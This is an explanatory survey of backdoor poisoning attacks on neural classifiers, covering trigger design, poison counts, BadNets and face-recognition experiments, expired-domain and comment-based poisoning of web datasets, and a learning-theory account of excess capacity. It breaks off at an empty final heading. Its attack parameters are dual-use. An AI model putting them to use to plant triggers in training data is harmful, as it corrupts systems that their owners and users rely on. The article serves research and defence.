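# Backdoor attacks as a general property of deep neural networks: the evidence from image and medical classifiers

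## What a backdoor is and how outside data carries it into a classifier

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned rule that makes the model give an answer chosen by an attacker whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. The trigger can be a few changed pixels in the corner of a photograph, a pair of black-framed glasses on a face or, in a table of hospital measurements, a particular set of missing values. An attacker usually plants the rule by adding altered examples to the data that someone else uses to train the model. Researchers first did this to deep neural networks in 2017, in BadNets and a handful of other works. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists attacks on text, audio and radio-signal classifiers as well as on image classifiers. Whether this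 makes backdoors a general property of such networks depends on what "general" means.

### Where a classifier's training data comes from

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, use the textbook case of a program that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its owner collects pictures, attaches a label to each and feeds the pairs to a deep neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations with a very large number of adjustable weights. The network turns the pixels into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. Training is a search for the weights θ that make the total error over all N examples as small as possible:

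$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is a picture, y_i is its label, f_θ(x_i) is the network's scores for that picture, and L is a penalty that grows as the scores depart from the label. The network learns from labeled examples alone, without a definition of a cat, and training will use any regularity in those examples that lowers the sum. A feature, in this sense, is any property of an input that helps predict the label, whether or not a person would have thought of it.

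Few owners produce all their training examples themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, describe how training sets have grown from thousands of hand-checked items to billions that crawlers collect from the web, too many for anyone to look through. Labels come from hired workers, volunteers, or captions found beside the images. In medicine, where images are scarce and labeling takes a specialist's time, hospitals pool what they have, sometimes through federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own patients' data and sends only model updates to a central server. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) points out that neither the server nor the developers can then inspect the data. Owners who lack enough data or computing power often start from a network that somebody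 else has trained.

### Three ways in

An attacker can plant a backdoor through data by contributing altered examples that the owner trains on in good faith. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) divides dataset creation into collection and labelling. An attacker who can interfere with labelling can mount a dirty-label attack, in which the altered examples carry false labels. One who only supplies pictures for the owner to label is limited to a clean-label attack, in which every label looks correct.

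Outsourced training gives the attacker far more control. The owner hands data and instructions to a company and gets back a finished model. A dishonest company can alter the data, the labels, the penalty L and every other setting of the training run. Theorists have described backdoors that such a trainer could plant and no efficient test could detect.

An attacker can take a popular pre-trained model, train a backdoor into it and upload the altered copy, which someone else then downloads and adapts to their own task. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, a paper from January 2025, states that further training cannot always remove the backdoor. Gao and colleagues list other ways to insert a backdoor, including tampering with machine-learning software and changing a model after it is deployed.

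Altered data is the main concern here because it bears most directly on whether backdoors are a general weakness of neural networks. If an honest trainer follows the standard procedure on altered data and a backdoor results, ordinary learning produced it. A hidden rule built in by a dishonest contractor is much weaker evidence about how networks learn.

### The measurements, on one example

For example, a classifier might be trained on 50,000 images, 5,000 from each of ten classes, one of which is "bird". An attacker could pick 500 images of other things, paint a small yellow square in the corner of each and relabel them "bird". The yellow square is the trigger, and a larger or brighter square would be a stronger trigger. The 500 images are poisoned examples, which are training examples that the attacker has altered or added. "Bird" is the target class, and the true classes of the images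 with the square are the source classes.

The poison count is 500. The poison fraction is the poisoned share of the training set, here 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. The same 500 images would make up only 0.01% of a training set of five million, yet people often confuse the count with the fraction. Guo and colleagues also compute the share within a class. After the relabelling, 5,500 images carry the label "bird", and about 9% of them are poisoned.

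The network enters the same search for good weights as before. The 500 false pairs simply add 500 terms to the sum.

The network is then tested on 10,000 new images, 1,000 per class. Without the yellow square, it classifies 9,400 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The attacker then adds the square to the 9,000 images that do not show birds, and the network classifies 8,910 of them as birds, an attack success rate of 99%. Guo and colleagues leave the target class out of this count. If the real birds were included, a network with no backdoor would score about 940 "successes" by correctly recognising birds.

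An owner usually checks a model on held-out images, which were not used in training. If none of them has a yellow square, nothing triggers the rule and the owner sees only the 94%. Gao and colleagues conclude that an owner cannot tell a backdoored model from a sound one by its accuracy on clean test samples.

A backdoor can even raise a network's test score if the test images are tainted too. Suppose the owner takes the 10,000 test images from the same tainted collection, so that 100 of them carry the square and the false label "bird". The backdoored network agrees with 99 of those labels and scores about 94.1%. A network without the backdoor that is equally accurate on clean images gives the true class of all 100, which counts as 100 mistakes, and scores about 93.1%. To expose the backdoor by testing, the owner would have to add the right trigger to images whose true class is known, but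 only the attacker knows the trigger.

### What a backdoor is not

People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a finished model misclassifies them. Both produce a wrong answer to a doctored input, but an adversarial example involves no change to the training. The attacker takes the network as it is and computes a disturbance that fools it, usually a new one for each input. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first picks a pattern, largely at will, and the training makes it work. A universal adversarial patch falls between the two, since it is a single disturbance that fools an untampered network on many inputs. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor, but they stress that the patch depends on the model, whereas the attacker can freely choose a backdoor's trigger.

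Older poisoning attacks alter the training data to make the model worse at everything, so the owner notices a drop in clean accuracy. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), therefore classifies backdoor poisoning as a violation of integrity, separate from attacks on availability, which affect whether the system is usable at all. It also distinguishes backdoors from targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants a particular input misclassified and needs no trigger.

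### Can an outsider really alter a public dataset?

For years, researchers studying poisoning assumed that an attacker could get altered examples into a training set. Carlini and colleagues were the first to show that this is practical at web scale. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or a name, and every user downloads the pictures afresh. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve any picture at the old address. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 408 million captioned images.

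That tiny fraction amounts to about 40,000 images. With $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, roughly 200,000 images, or at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older set of about 100,000 photographs of faces, which is only about 600 images. The attacker would control a smaller fraction of the larger dataset but far more images, so it matters a good deal whether a backdoor depends on the fraction or the number of images.

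Buying expired domains helps an attacker only if people still download the images in the published lists. To check this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. An attacker can't change the captions in the published list, but can choose domains by their captions and serve pictures of something else. A simulated attack confirmed that this works, though it was targeted poisoning, which aimed to have one particular image misread and used no trigger.

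They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack, in domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found nothing malicious in two datasets. The closest match was a speculator's domain that returned advertisements.

The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file that lets users check that the file has not changed since the curator saw it. Six of the ten datasets have adopted such checks. Three large collections released after the warning had none, and nearly all the tools for downloading FaceScrub ignored the hashes it published. Strict checking also discards harmless data, because an exact hash rejects a resized picture as well as a poisoned one. By August 2022, some 183 million of the pictures in LAION-400M had changed since its release, for harmless reasons as far as the researchers could tell.

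The newest evidence concerns text. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a United States government programme on backdoors, calls the poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical", but it relies on the same expired-domain method. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would reach the training text of a language model. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In a simulation on stored pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that held them then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%. Someone who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final collection would have to comment on about 190,000,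 which is laborious by hand but feasible for a program. Advertisements, the other channel they tried, did not get through.

Opponents of AI already run tools that feed nonsense to web crawlers, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) could study real cases in *Anti-AI in the Wild* instead of simulating them. They verified 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies many text datasets, and found one page in FineWeb, a released training set. Filtering offers little protection, since film reviews containing a known backdoor trigger survived three public filtering pipelines at the same rate as their clean originals. However, the researchers did not train models on the tools' output or study images.

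Deliberately corrupted text does reach real training collections. For photographs, the best figures are still those of Carlini and colleagues, from 2022 and 2023, and they describe an opportunity for attack that nobody is known to have used. These figures don't apply to hospital archives, which do not come from the open web. An attacker would need inside access through a contributing hospital, a labeller or a member of staff. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research on poisoning and backdoors tends to assume attackers can alter a larger share of the training data than companies expose. They did not dismiss the threat, because some attacks require altering very little data.

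### Three readings of "general property"

The loosest claim of generality is that backdoor attacks have worked on many kinds of task. Success on data as different as photographs, X-rays and blood tests would support this claim, especially if separate groups achieved it with different networks. Repeated failure on some kind of data would count against it, as would finding that the successes came from only a few popular benchmarks. A long list of successes is weaker evidence than it looks, because failed attacks are seldom published.

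Backdoors might also be general in the sense that they are easy to plant. An attacker would then need only a few poisoned examples, a faint trigger and the access an outsider can realistically get, with no knowledge of the owner's network. This claim would be weaker if the attack's success rate collapsed at realistic amounts of poisoned data, or if success depended on training details that only an insider could know. Needing few poisoned examples and needing only a small fraction of the training data are separate claims, and one may hold without the other.

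The strongest reading is that backdoors are inherent in how networks learn. Demonstrations alone cannot establish this, because they might all exploit the same correctable flaw in training. Establishing it requires an argument about learning itself, such as a proof that any model with enough capacity for the real task can also learn the attacker's rule, or evidence that ordinary training learns a trigger by the same process as it learns a cat's ears. The most damaging finding would be a training method that preserves accuracy on clean data and reliably prevents triggers from working, including triggers designed with that method in mind.

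## How an image classifier learns to obey a trigger

The training program works through the images in small random batches. For each weight in the network, it calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the penalty on the current batch. These directions make up the gradient. The program adjusts all the weights accordingly, then moves on to the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training usually takes dozens of epochs. The 500 images with the yellow square go through the same procedure as the other 49,500, and a batch of 100 contains, on average, one image with the square.

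### One poisoned image in a batch

Suppose the poisoned image in a batch shows a truck, has the yellow square in its corner and is falsely labelled "bird". Early in training the network gives it a low score for "bird", so the penalty is high. The gradient then strengthens every connection from something in the picture to the "bird" score, including connections from the wheels, the grey metal and the road as well as the square.

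Most of these connections do not last. If the attacker picked the 500 images evenly from the nine other classes, about 56 of them are trucks, and more than 4,900 trucks still carry the right label. Those trucks weaken the link between wheels and "bird" far more often than the 56 strengthen it. But all 500 poisoned images contain the yellow square, so they all strengthen its connection to "bird". The network ends up with a detector, a set of weights that respond to the square and raise the score for "bird".

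Training on clean images does not weaken the detector for the yellow square. Clean images do not have the square in their corner, so the detector does not respond to them. It therefore does not affect their classification or add to their loss, and their gradients do not correct it. Clean images could correct the detector only if a fair number of them happened to contain the square under other labels.

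A truck image with the trigger added still has the features of a truck, and the trigger detector has to outweigh them. As long as features such as wheels determine the prediction, the network's output disagrees with the false label on the poisoned image, and the gradient keeps strengthening the detector.

### Poisoned images come first

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) recorded this process under nine attacks. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and trained a convolutional network on it. The early layers of such a network consist of small filters that each respond to one local pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. Under all nine attacks, the average penalty fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and under six the penalty on the poisoned images was close to zero after two epochs.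 The network also fitted the poisoned images of the more successful attacks sooner. The researchers left out data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that many trainers apply to their images, because it hinders backdoors, so the experiments favoured the attacker in this respect.

Guan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Neural Networks with Neural Networks*, call the effect early fitting and looked for its cause. A trigger is simpler than a bird, which is part of the answer, but poisoned images also help one another. When the network trains on one image (x′, y′), its penalty on another image (x, y) falls by roughly

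$$r \approx \beta\ \nabla L(x,y)\cdot\nabla L(x',y')$$

where β is the size of the training step and the two ∇L terms are the gradients for the two images. If the gradients point the same way, training on one image lowers the penalty on the other. Guan and colleagues checked this estimate against the actual change for 250 random pairs of images, and the two agreed closely.

Averaging over all pairs gives the difference between how fast the penalty falls on poisoned images and how fast it falls on clean ones:

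$$\eta\, r_{bb}\;-\;(1-\eta)\, r_{cc}\;+\;(1-2\eta)\, r_{bc}$$

Here η is the poison fraction, r_bb is the average help that one poisoned image gives another, r_cc is the same average for two clean images, and r_bc is the help between a poisoned and a clean image. With 10% poison, the first term was far larger than the other two in the early epochs under each of three attacks. Because clean images outnumber poisoned ones nine to one, the first term can exceed the second only if one poisoned image helps another more than nine times as much as one clean image helps another.

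Poisoned images can resemble one another to the network without looking alike to a person. They already do so in the first layers when the trigger is a fixed patch, but if the trigger is a slight warping of the whole picture, the resemblance appears only in the deeper layers, which combine simple patterns into complex ones, and the network learns it there. Fitting the poisoned images early in training is a common symptom of a backdoor, but Guan and colleagues also report a trigger of their own design that works without it.

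### A proof for a small network

Measurements like these show that networks learn triggers quickly. Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that, under certain conditions, a network trained in the ordinary way must learn them.

Each artificial image consists of separate patches. One patch holds a feature that identifies the class, and the others hold random noise. There are two classes and K equally common features. The attacker replaces one noise patch with the trigger and falsifies the label. The network has one layer of trainable filters and adds up their outputs.

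Let g be a filter's response to the trigger. Early in training it grows at a rate of roughly

$$\frac{dg}{dt}\approx\frac{m}{N}\,\lVert v\rVert^2\, g^2$$

where m is the poison count, N the number of training images and ‖v‖ the trigger strength. Because the rate depends on the square of the response itself, growth is slow at first and then abrupt. The response starts at about σ‖v‖, where σ is the typical size of the random initial weights. The time until it becomes large, and the corresponding time for a genuine feature of strength ‖u‖, are then approximately

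$$T_{\text{trigger}}\approx\frac{N}{m\,\sigma\,\lVert v\rVert^{3}}\qquad\qquad T_{\text{feature}}\approx\frac{K}{\sigma\,\lVert u\rVert^{3}}$$

Li and Liu describe learning as a race between the trigger and the genuine features. With N training images and K equally common features, each feature appears in N/K images, while the trigger appears in m poisoned images. For 50,000 images and 100 features, each feature would appear in 500 images, so the network would learn an equally strong trigger just as fast from 500 poisoned images. Doubling the trigger's strength would cut the time needed to learn it to an eighth.

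The theorem shows that if m‖v‖² is much larger than N/K, the trained network has high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, with a probability that approaches 1 as image size increases. Trained on clean data alone, the same network learns the features and ignores the trigger. The proof also shows that when a feature and the trigger appear together, the trigger determines the output, because the false labels prevent the response to the features from outgrowing the response to the trigger.

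The theorem holds only under strict conditions, the first being that a filter tuned to the trigger or to any one feature gives no response to the others. The poisoned images must also be a vanishingly small share of the training set. Each patch must contain far more numbers than there are training images, but a whole CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers and the training set has 50,000 images. The theorem covers attacks that use false labels and a fixed patch, on a network where only the first layer learns. It describes a mechanism that can be followed in full, but it cannot be used to predict what an attack on a real dataset would require, because nobody can count the features in a collection of photographs.

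Li and Liu's experiments on handwritten digits illustrate the gap. The theorem's condition concerns the poison fraction, m/N, but with that fraction held at 2%, the attack success rate was 1.0% with 4,000 training images and 98.9% with 8,000. Clean accuracy stayed above 99% throughout. The number of poisoned images was a better predictor of success. With 160 poisoned images, the rate was 96.3% among 4,000 and 98.9% among 8,000, although it was only 3.0% among 2,000. Training time is one likely reason the attack did better with larger sets. The researchers kept the other settings unchanged, and a network takes more steps to go through a larger set the same number of times, which gives the detector longer to form.

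They also examined a backdoored network that they had trained on CIFAR-10 and found that its internal representations of triggered images did not cluster with those of genuine members of the target class. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported a compatible result in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, where they estimated how much information about the input reaches a network's last hidden layer. When the trigger was a plain patch, more information reached that layer from poisoned images than from clean ones. They concluded that the network encodes the trigger and the original content side by side. On this evidence, a network that labels a marked truck as a bird still represents the truck, but the trigger overrides that content in determining the label.

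### Why learned features make the attack cheaper

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, reduced the detector to a single artificial neuron:

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\frac{\beta}{2}\,(u\cdot x)^2+c$$

The first and last terms form a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. The middle term is a simple learned feature that responds to large movements in the direction u, and β (not the step size above) sets the feature's weight. The two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points, and the attacker shifts some points of one class in the trigger's direction and changes their labels.

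When the neuron is trained on clean data, β is exactly zero, and poisoning the data makes it nonzero. If u is aligned with the trigger, β grows in proportion to the poison fraction and to the square of the trigger strength. Clean accuracy changes in proportion to the square of the poison fraction, so a small fraction barely affects it.

A linear classifier without the middle term can also learn a trigger, but only by tilting its boundary. If the poison fraction falls by a factor of 100, the attacker must make the trigger ten times stronger to have the same effect on this classifier, but only about three times stronger on one with the learned feature. In an example based on images of the digits 3 and 8, with 1% of one class poisoned, the success rate was 97% with the learned feature and 15% without it.

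These formulas assume that u already points at the trigger. When the researchers let training choose u as well, it reached 60% to 95% of the best possible alignment. The digit example used random points with the same averages and spread as the digit images, not the images themselves. Seddik and Seddik also used digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 to compare two versions of a full network, one with its features frozen at the start and one that learned them. At every poison fraction, a weaker trigger was enough for the version that learned its features. Forming new features is the main reason to use a deep network, so this result supports the view that backdoors are inherent in how such networks learn.

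*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), however, describes a range of training settings in which models resisted backdoor poisoning while remaining highly accurate on clean samples. If such settings existed for large networks, and withstood attackers who knew about them, vulnerability to backdoors would look more like an avoidable side effect of how people usually train networks.

### Digits and road signs

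In the best-known demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) began with a small convolutional network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. Their trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which was dark in every clean image. They tested all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. In the worst case, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen label for 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Poisoning 10% of the training images was enough to implant a backdoor.

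In a harder version, the trigger made the network answer with the next digit up, so it labelled a marked 3 as a 4. The network had to recognise the digit, detect the trigger and combine the two. It gave the intended wrong answer for more than 99% of marked images. Some of its first-layer filters appeared to respond only to the trigger.

Gu and colleagues assumed the attacker was a dishonest contractor, and in some runs they adjusted the step size or batch size to make the training work. Their digit results are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary training than those of Li and Liu.

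The road-sign experiment used 8,612 American street images and Faster R-CNN, a network that locates signs in a picture and then classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. It was meant to make the network classify stop signs as speed limits.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
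|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The averages don't show that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3% when the bomb was the trigger. A careful owner might notice that drop. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign in the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

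This network had no filters that obviously detected the trigger, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. But its last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that activated only when a sticker was present.

These neurons also matter when someone else adapts the network. Gu and colleagues retrained it to classify Swedish signs, using only clean images. They followed the common practice of retraining the final layers and leaving the filters unchanged. The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the sticker. Accuracy in an equivalent network without a backdoor fell from 72.7% to 70.2%, so most of the loss came from the backdoor rather than from the sticker covering part of the sign. The larger drop of 25% in the paper's summary is for a version in which the attacker had first amplified the trigger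 neurons. Twentyfold amplification also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%. In both versions, the backdoor still caused extra mistakes but no longer produced an answer chosen by the attacker.

### Faces and glasses

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker with far less control, who could add some photographs to a training set but knew nothing about the network or the other images. They trained DeepID, a face-recognition network, on pictures of 1,283 people from a collection of about 600,000 pictures. When trained without poisoned photographs, it identified 97.83% of test faces correctly. The attacker wanted the network to identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a particular person.

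The paper's best-known result is that about 50 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 90%. That is less than 0.01% of the 600,000 images. But each person has fewer than 500 photographs on average, so 57 false ones would make up about a tenth of the target person's pictures.

The attack's success also depended heavily on the trigger. To make the poisoned images harder to spot, Chen and colleagues mixed the pattern into them at only 20% strength, then used a stronger version to set off the backdoor. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98% in all the following cases.

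| Trigger, at 20% strength in training | Strength in use | Poison count | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise over the whole picture | 20% | 115 | 53.7% |
| Random noise over the whole picture | 50% | 115 | 97.4% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium size | 100% | 57 | above 90% |
| Black-framed glasses, large | 100% | 57 | 7.3% |
| Black-framed glasses, medium size | 100% | 115 | 22.1% |
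| Any of the glasses tested | 100% | 577 | above 90% |

The black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned images as the sunglasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the frames cover less of the face, which fits Li and Liu's formula, in which learning time falls steeply as the trigger gets stronger. The noise results show that an attacker can train a network on a faint pattern and later present a bolder one. Glasses that the attacker had not used as a trigger in training never set off the backdoor.

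Another experiment used only five poisoned images, and the attack succeeded in all ten runs. But all five were variants of one photograph, and the backdoor worked only for further variants of it. This is closer to targeted poisoning of a single input than to a trigger that anyone can wear.

Real glasses worked less reliably. Five friends of the researchers each posed in sunglasses and in reading glasses from five angles. For each person, the attacker trained the backdoor on photographs of the other four and on digitally edited faces. With 40 poisoned images, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two people. For the other three, they failed in at least one photograph even with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses were less reliable than the sunglasses, but with 80 poisoned images they fooled the network in at least one of the five photographs of each person.

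Starting from a clean network gave only partial protection. Chen and colleagues took VGG-Face, a network others had trained on faces, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned set. The faint purple sunglasses now needed 1,154 poisoned images for the attack to succeed 95.1% of the time, while random noise needed 11 to reach 99.9%. The frozen layers could not have learned to detect the noise, so they must already have responded to it distinctively, and the last layer only had to connect that response to a name.

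### Correct labels, faint patterns and triggers that move

Later attackers stopped using false labels. In a clean-label attack on the bird classifier, they would add the yellow square only to images of real birds. This attack is harder to carry out because the network can classify these images correctly from the feathers and wings, with little reliance on the square. Attackers can get around this by distorting the birds slightly, so that their natural features become less useful and the trigger becomes the easier clue.

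The measurements of Li and colleagues partly fit this account. The network took more than two epochs to fit the poisoned images from three of the attacks they tested. These included two clean-label attacks, one that marked images with a wave pattern and one that altered them to resemble a different class in the network's internal representation. But the network fit the images from another clean-label attack as quickly as those from most of the dirty-label attacks, so a correct label doesn't reliably slow the learning of a trigger.

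A clean-label attack also limits how many images an attacker can poison, because they must all come from the target class, which in CIFAR-10 is a tenth of the training set. Liu and colleagues altered 10% of that class in their clean-label experiment, or 500 images, which is 1% of the training set. In their dirty-label experiments, they altered 10% of every class.

Other researchers made the trigger hard to see by warping the picture slightly or hiding the pattern in its high-frequency detail. Such triggers get past a person who looks through the images, but they aren't necessarily harder to detect with a program that monitors training. Liu and colleagues devised a measure of how similar the course of training is for poisoned and clean images. By that measure, the conspicuous BadNets patch blended in better than many triggers that people cannot see.

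The trigger can also vary from image to image. In the attack known as Dynamic, it takes a different form in each one, so an inspector has no single patch to find. The poisoned images share a rule for producing the pattern, and the network learns that rule. Dynamic was one of the attacks whose images Li and colleagues' network fitted within two epochs, and they report that it can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples.

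### Photographs beyond the test sets

Across these experiments, image classifiers learned solid, faint, warped, variable and physical triggers from both falsely and correctly labeled images, while their accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The attacks did not always work, however. The same network that learned one pair of glasses as a trigger from 57 images almost completely failed to learn another pair.

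The experiments cover a narrower range of networks than of triggers. DeepID, VGG-Face and Faster R-CNN are old designs, and even in 2025 Liu and colleagues tracked training on ResNet-18, a design from 2015, using 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images. All of these networks are convolutional. Many current image systems instead use vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and learn how to combine information from all of them. The argument from shared gradients does not depend on convolution, so it predicts that a transformer would learn a trigger too, but none of these experiments tests this.

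The trigger's size relative to the picture also matters. A sticker three pixels wide spans almost a tenth of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture but would be a speck in a phone photograph, and random cropping during training may remove it altogether. The road signs and faces are closer to ordinary photographs, but the physical tests covered only one stop sign and five people with two pairs of glasses.

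## The capacity a learner needs for a backdoor to fit

Almost all the experiments so far used neural networks, so they cannot show how much of the vulnerability to backdoors comes from the network itself. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) considers classifiers in general. It proves that, under strict assumptions, a learner can fit a backdoor exactly when it has excess capacity, meaning that it can classify all the clean data correctly and still give either label to some inputs that never occur in the clean data.

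### The learner and the attacker

Every input belongs to one of two classes, plus or minus, and a rule h\*, the true labeller, gives the correct one. The learner chooses from a fixed collection of classifiers, called a hypothesis class, such as all straight boundaries or all settings of the weights in one network. The collection includes h\*, so a perfect classifier is available. The learner picks any classifier that makes as few mistakes as possible on the training set.

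The attacker has a patch, which is a change to an input that leaves its true class alone:

$$h^*(\text{patch}(x)) = h^*(x)$$

Painting a yellow square in the corner of a truck image is a patch because the image still shows a truck. The attacker knows h\* and the distribution of the clean data. He creates m poisoned examples for a dirty-label attack by patching random inputs from outside the target class.

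Manoj and Blum count the attack as a success if two conditions hold. First, some classifier in the collection must agree with every label in the training set, including the false ones. Second, however many clean examples the learner has, the classifier it picks must, with probability at least 1 − δ, assign the target class to at least a fraction 1 − ε of patched inputs. With enough clean examples, that classifier will also be almost perfect on new clean inputs.

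### A backdoor in two dimensions

Suppose each input is a point in the plane, and the learner can separate the classes only with a straight line through the origin. Such a classifier has two weights and labels an input "plus" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. Every clean input is either (1, 0), which is a plus, or (−1, 0), which is a minus. The second coordinate is always zero, like the corner pixel that was dark in every clean digit in the BadNets experiment.

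The attacker's patch adds (0, 3). It turns the minus point (−1, 0) into (−1, 3), and the attacker labels the result plus.

| Training point | Label | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | plus | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | minus | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 3), poisoned | plus | −1 | 2 |

Without the poison, the learner could choose the weights (1, 0). Only weights such as (1, 1) fit all three points once the poison is added, and these classify every patched minus point as plus. The clean data require w₁ to be positive but don't constrain w₂, so the attacker can set w₂ without affecting clean inputs.

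Now suppose the clean data are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The first coordinate still decides the class. To fit the poisoned point, w₂ must still be more than a third of w₁. But then the clean point (−0.1, 0.5), which is a minus, gets a score above zero, and the classifier labels it plus. The boundary has tilted by at least 18 degrees, which puts about 10% of the clean inputs on the wrong side. The attacker can no longer use the second coordinate without causing errors on clean inputs, because the clean data now vary along it too.

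### Memorization capacity

The VC dimension is the usual measure of how rich a hypothesis class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class's classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight boundaries through the origin of the plane have a VC dimension of 2. They can give the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) any of the four combinations of labels, but they can't produce all eight combinations for any set of three points.

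The VC dimension ignores the real task, which may already use up some of this freedom. Manoj and Blum therefore define the memorization capacity as what remains once the classifier has to get the clean data right. It is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs, X₁ to X_k, such that for every choice of labels b₁ to b_k some classifier ĥ in the collection satisfies

$$\hat h(x)=b_i \ \text{ for all } x \text{ in } X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1$$

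where D is the distribution of the clean data. The second condition must hold whichever label each set receives, so clean inputs can fall into these sets only with probability zero. That is why Manoj and Blum call the sets irrelevant.

The capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension, because one point from each of the k sets gives k points that the classifiers can label in every way. The capacity is 1 in the first version of the example, because only w₂ can still vary, and 0 in the second.

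Both versions are instances of more general results. If the inputs have d dimensions and the clean data occupy only s of them, a linear classifier has a memorization capacity of at least d − s. If the clean data fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) and the boundary must pass through the origin, the capacity is zero. The proof of the second result uses the fact that a straight line can cross a flat boundary only once. A classifier that is right almost everywhere in the region therefore cannot be wrong in an isolated pocket of it.

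Richer classifiers can have such pockets. Manoj and Blum take inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and let the learner use any rule that switches between plus and minus up to d times, although the true rule switches only s times. Each isolated point that the learner labels wrongly takes two switches, one into the wrong label and one back, so the capacity is at least half of d − s, rounded down. The capacity can therefore be large even when the clean data fill the whole space. This resembles ordinary practice with neural networks, where the owner does not know how complicated the true rule is and picks a model more flexible than the task needs.

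### Why spare capacity lets an attack in

A backdoor can fit only if the attacker can apply at least one patch for which the learner can memorize the full set of patched inputs. The paper's ninth theorem states that a successful attack exists if the learner's capacity for such sets is at least 1.

To see why, note that some classifier in the collection then gives the target label to every patched input and is right on all the clean data. It makes no mistakes on the poisoned training set, so the learner will end up with a classifier that also makes none. The learner may pick a different one, but a standard result in learning theory covers every candidate at once. Suppose the poison count is at least

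$$m=\frac{C}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}(H)+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where H is the hypothesis class and C is a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the poisoned examples also gives the target label to at least a share 1 − ε of new patched inputs. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula.

The example shows why one poisoned point may not be enough. Let the minus inputs range from (−1, 0) to (−2, 0). The weights (1, 0.4) fit the poisoned point (−1, 3) with a score of 0.2, but the patched point (−2, 3) scores −0.8 and still gets its true label. If the attacker adds more poisoned points along the range, weights like these no longer fit them all.

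If the learner's capacity for patched inputs is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own patch and target.

The tenth theorem covers the opposite case, showing that no attack can meet the conditions for success if the capacity for patched inputs is zero. Manoj and Blum prove this by contradiction, assuming that an attack does succeed. If patched inputs appear in the clean data with positive probability, the backdoored classifier labels nearly all of them wrongly, so its error on clean data cannot fall towards zero. If they never appear, the backdoored classifier gives them the target label while h\* gives them the other one, and both classifiers are right on the clean data. The learner can then give the patched inputs either label, so the capacity is at least 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is zero.

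### How much the attacker has to know

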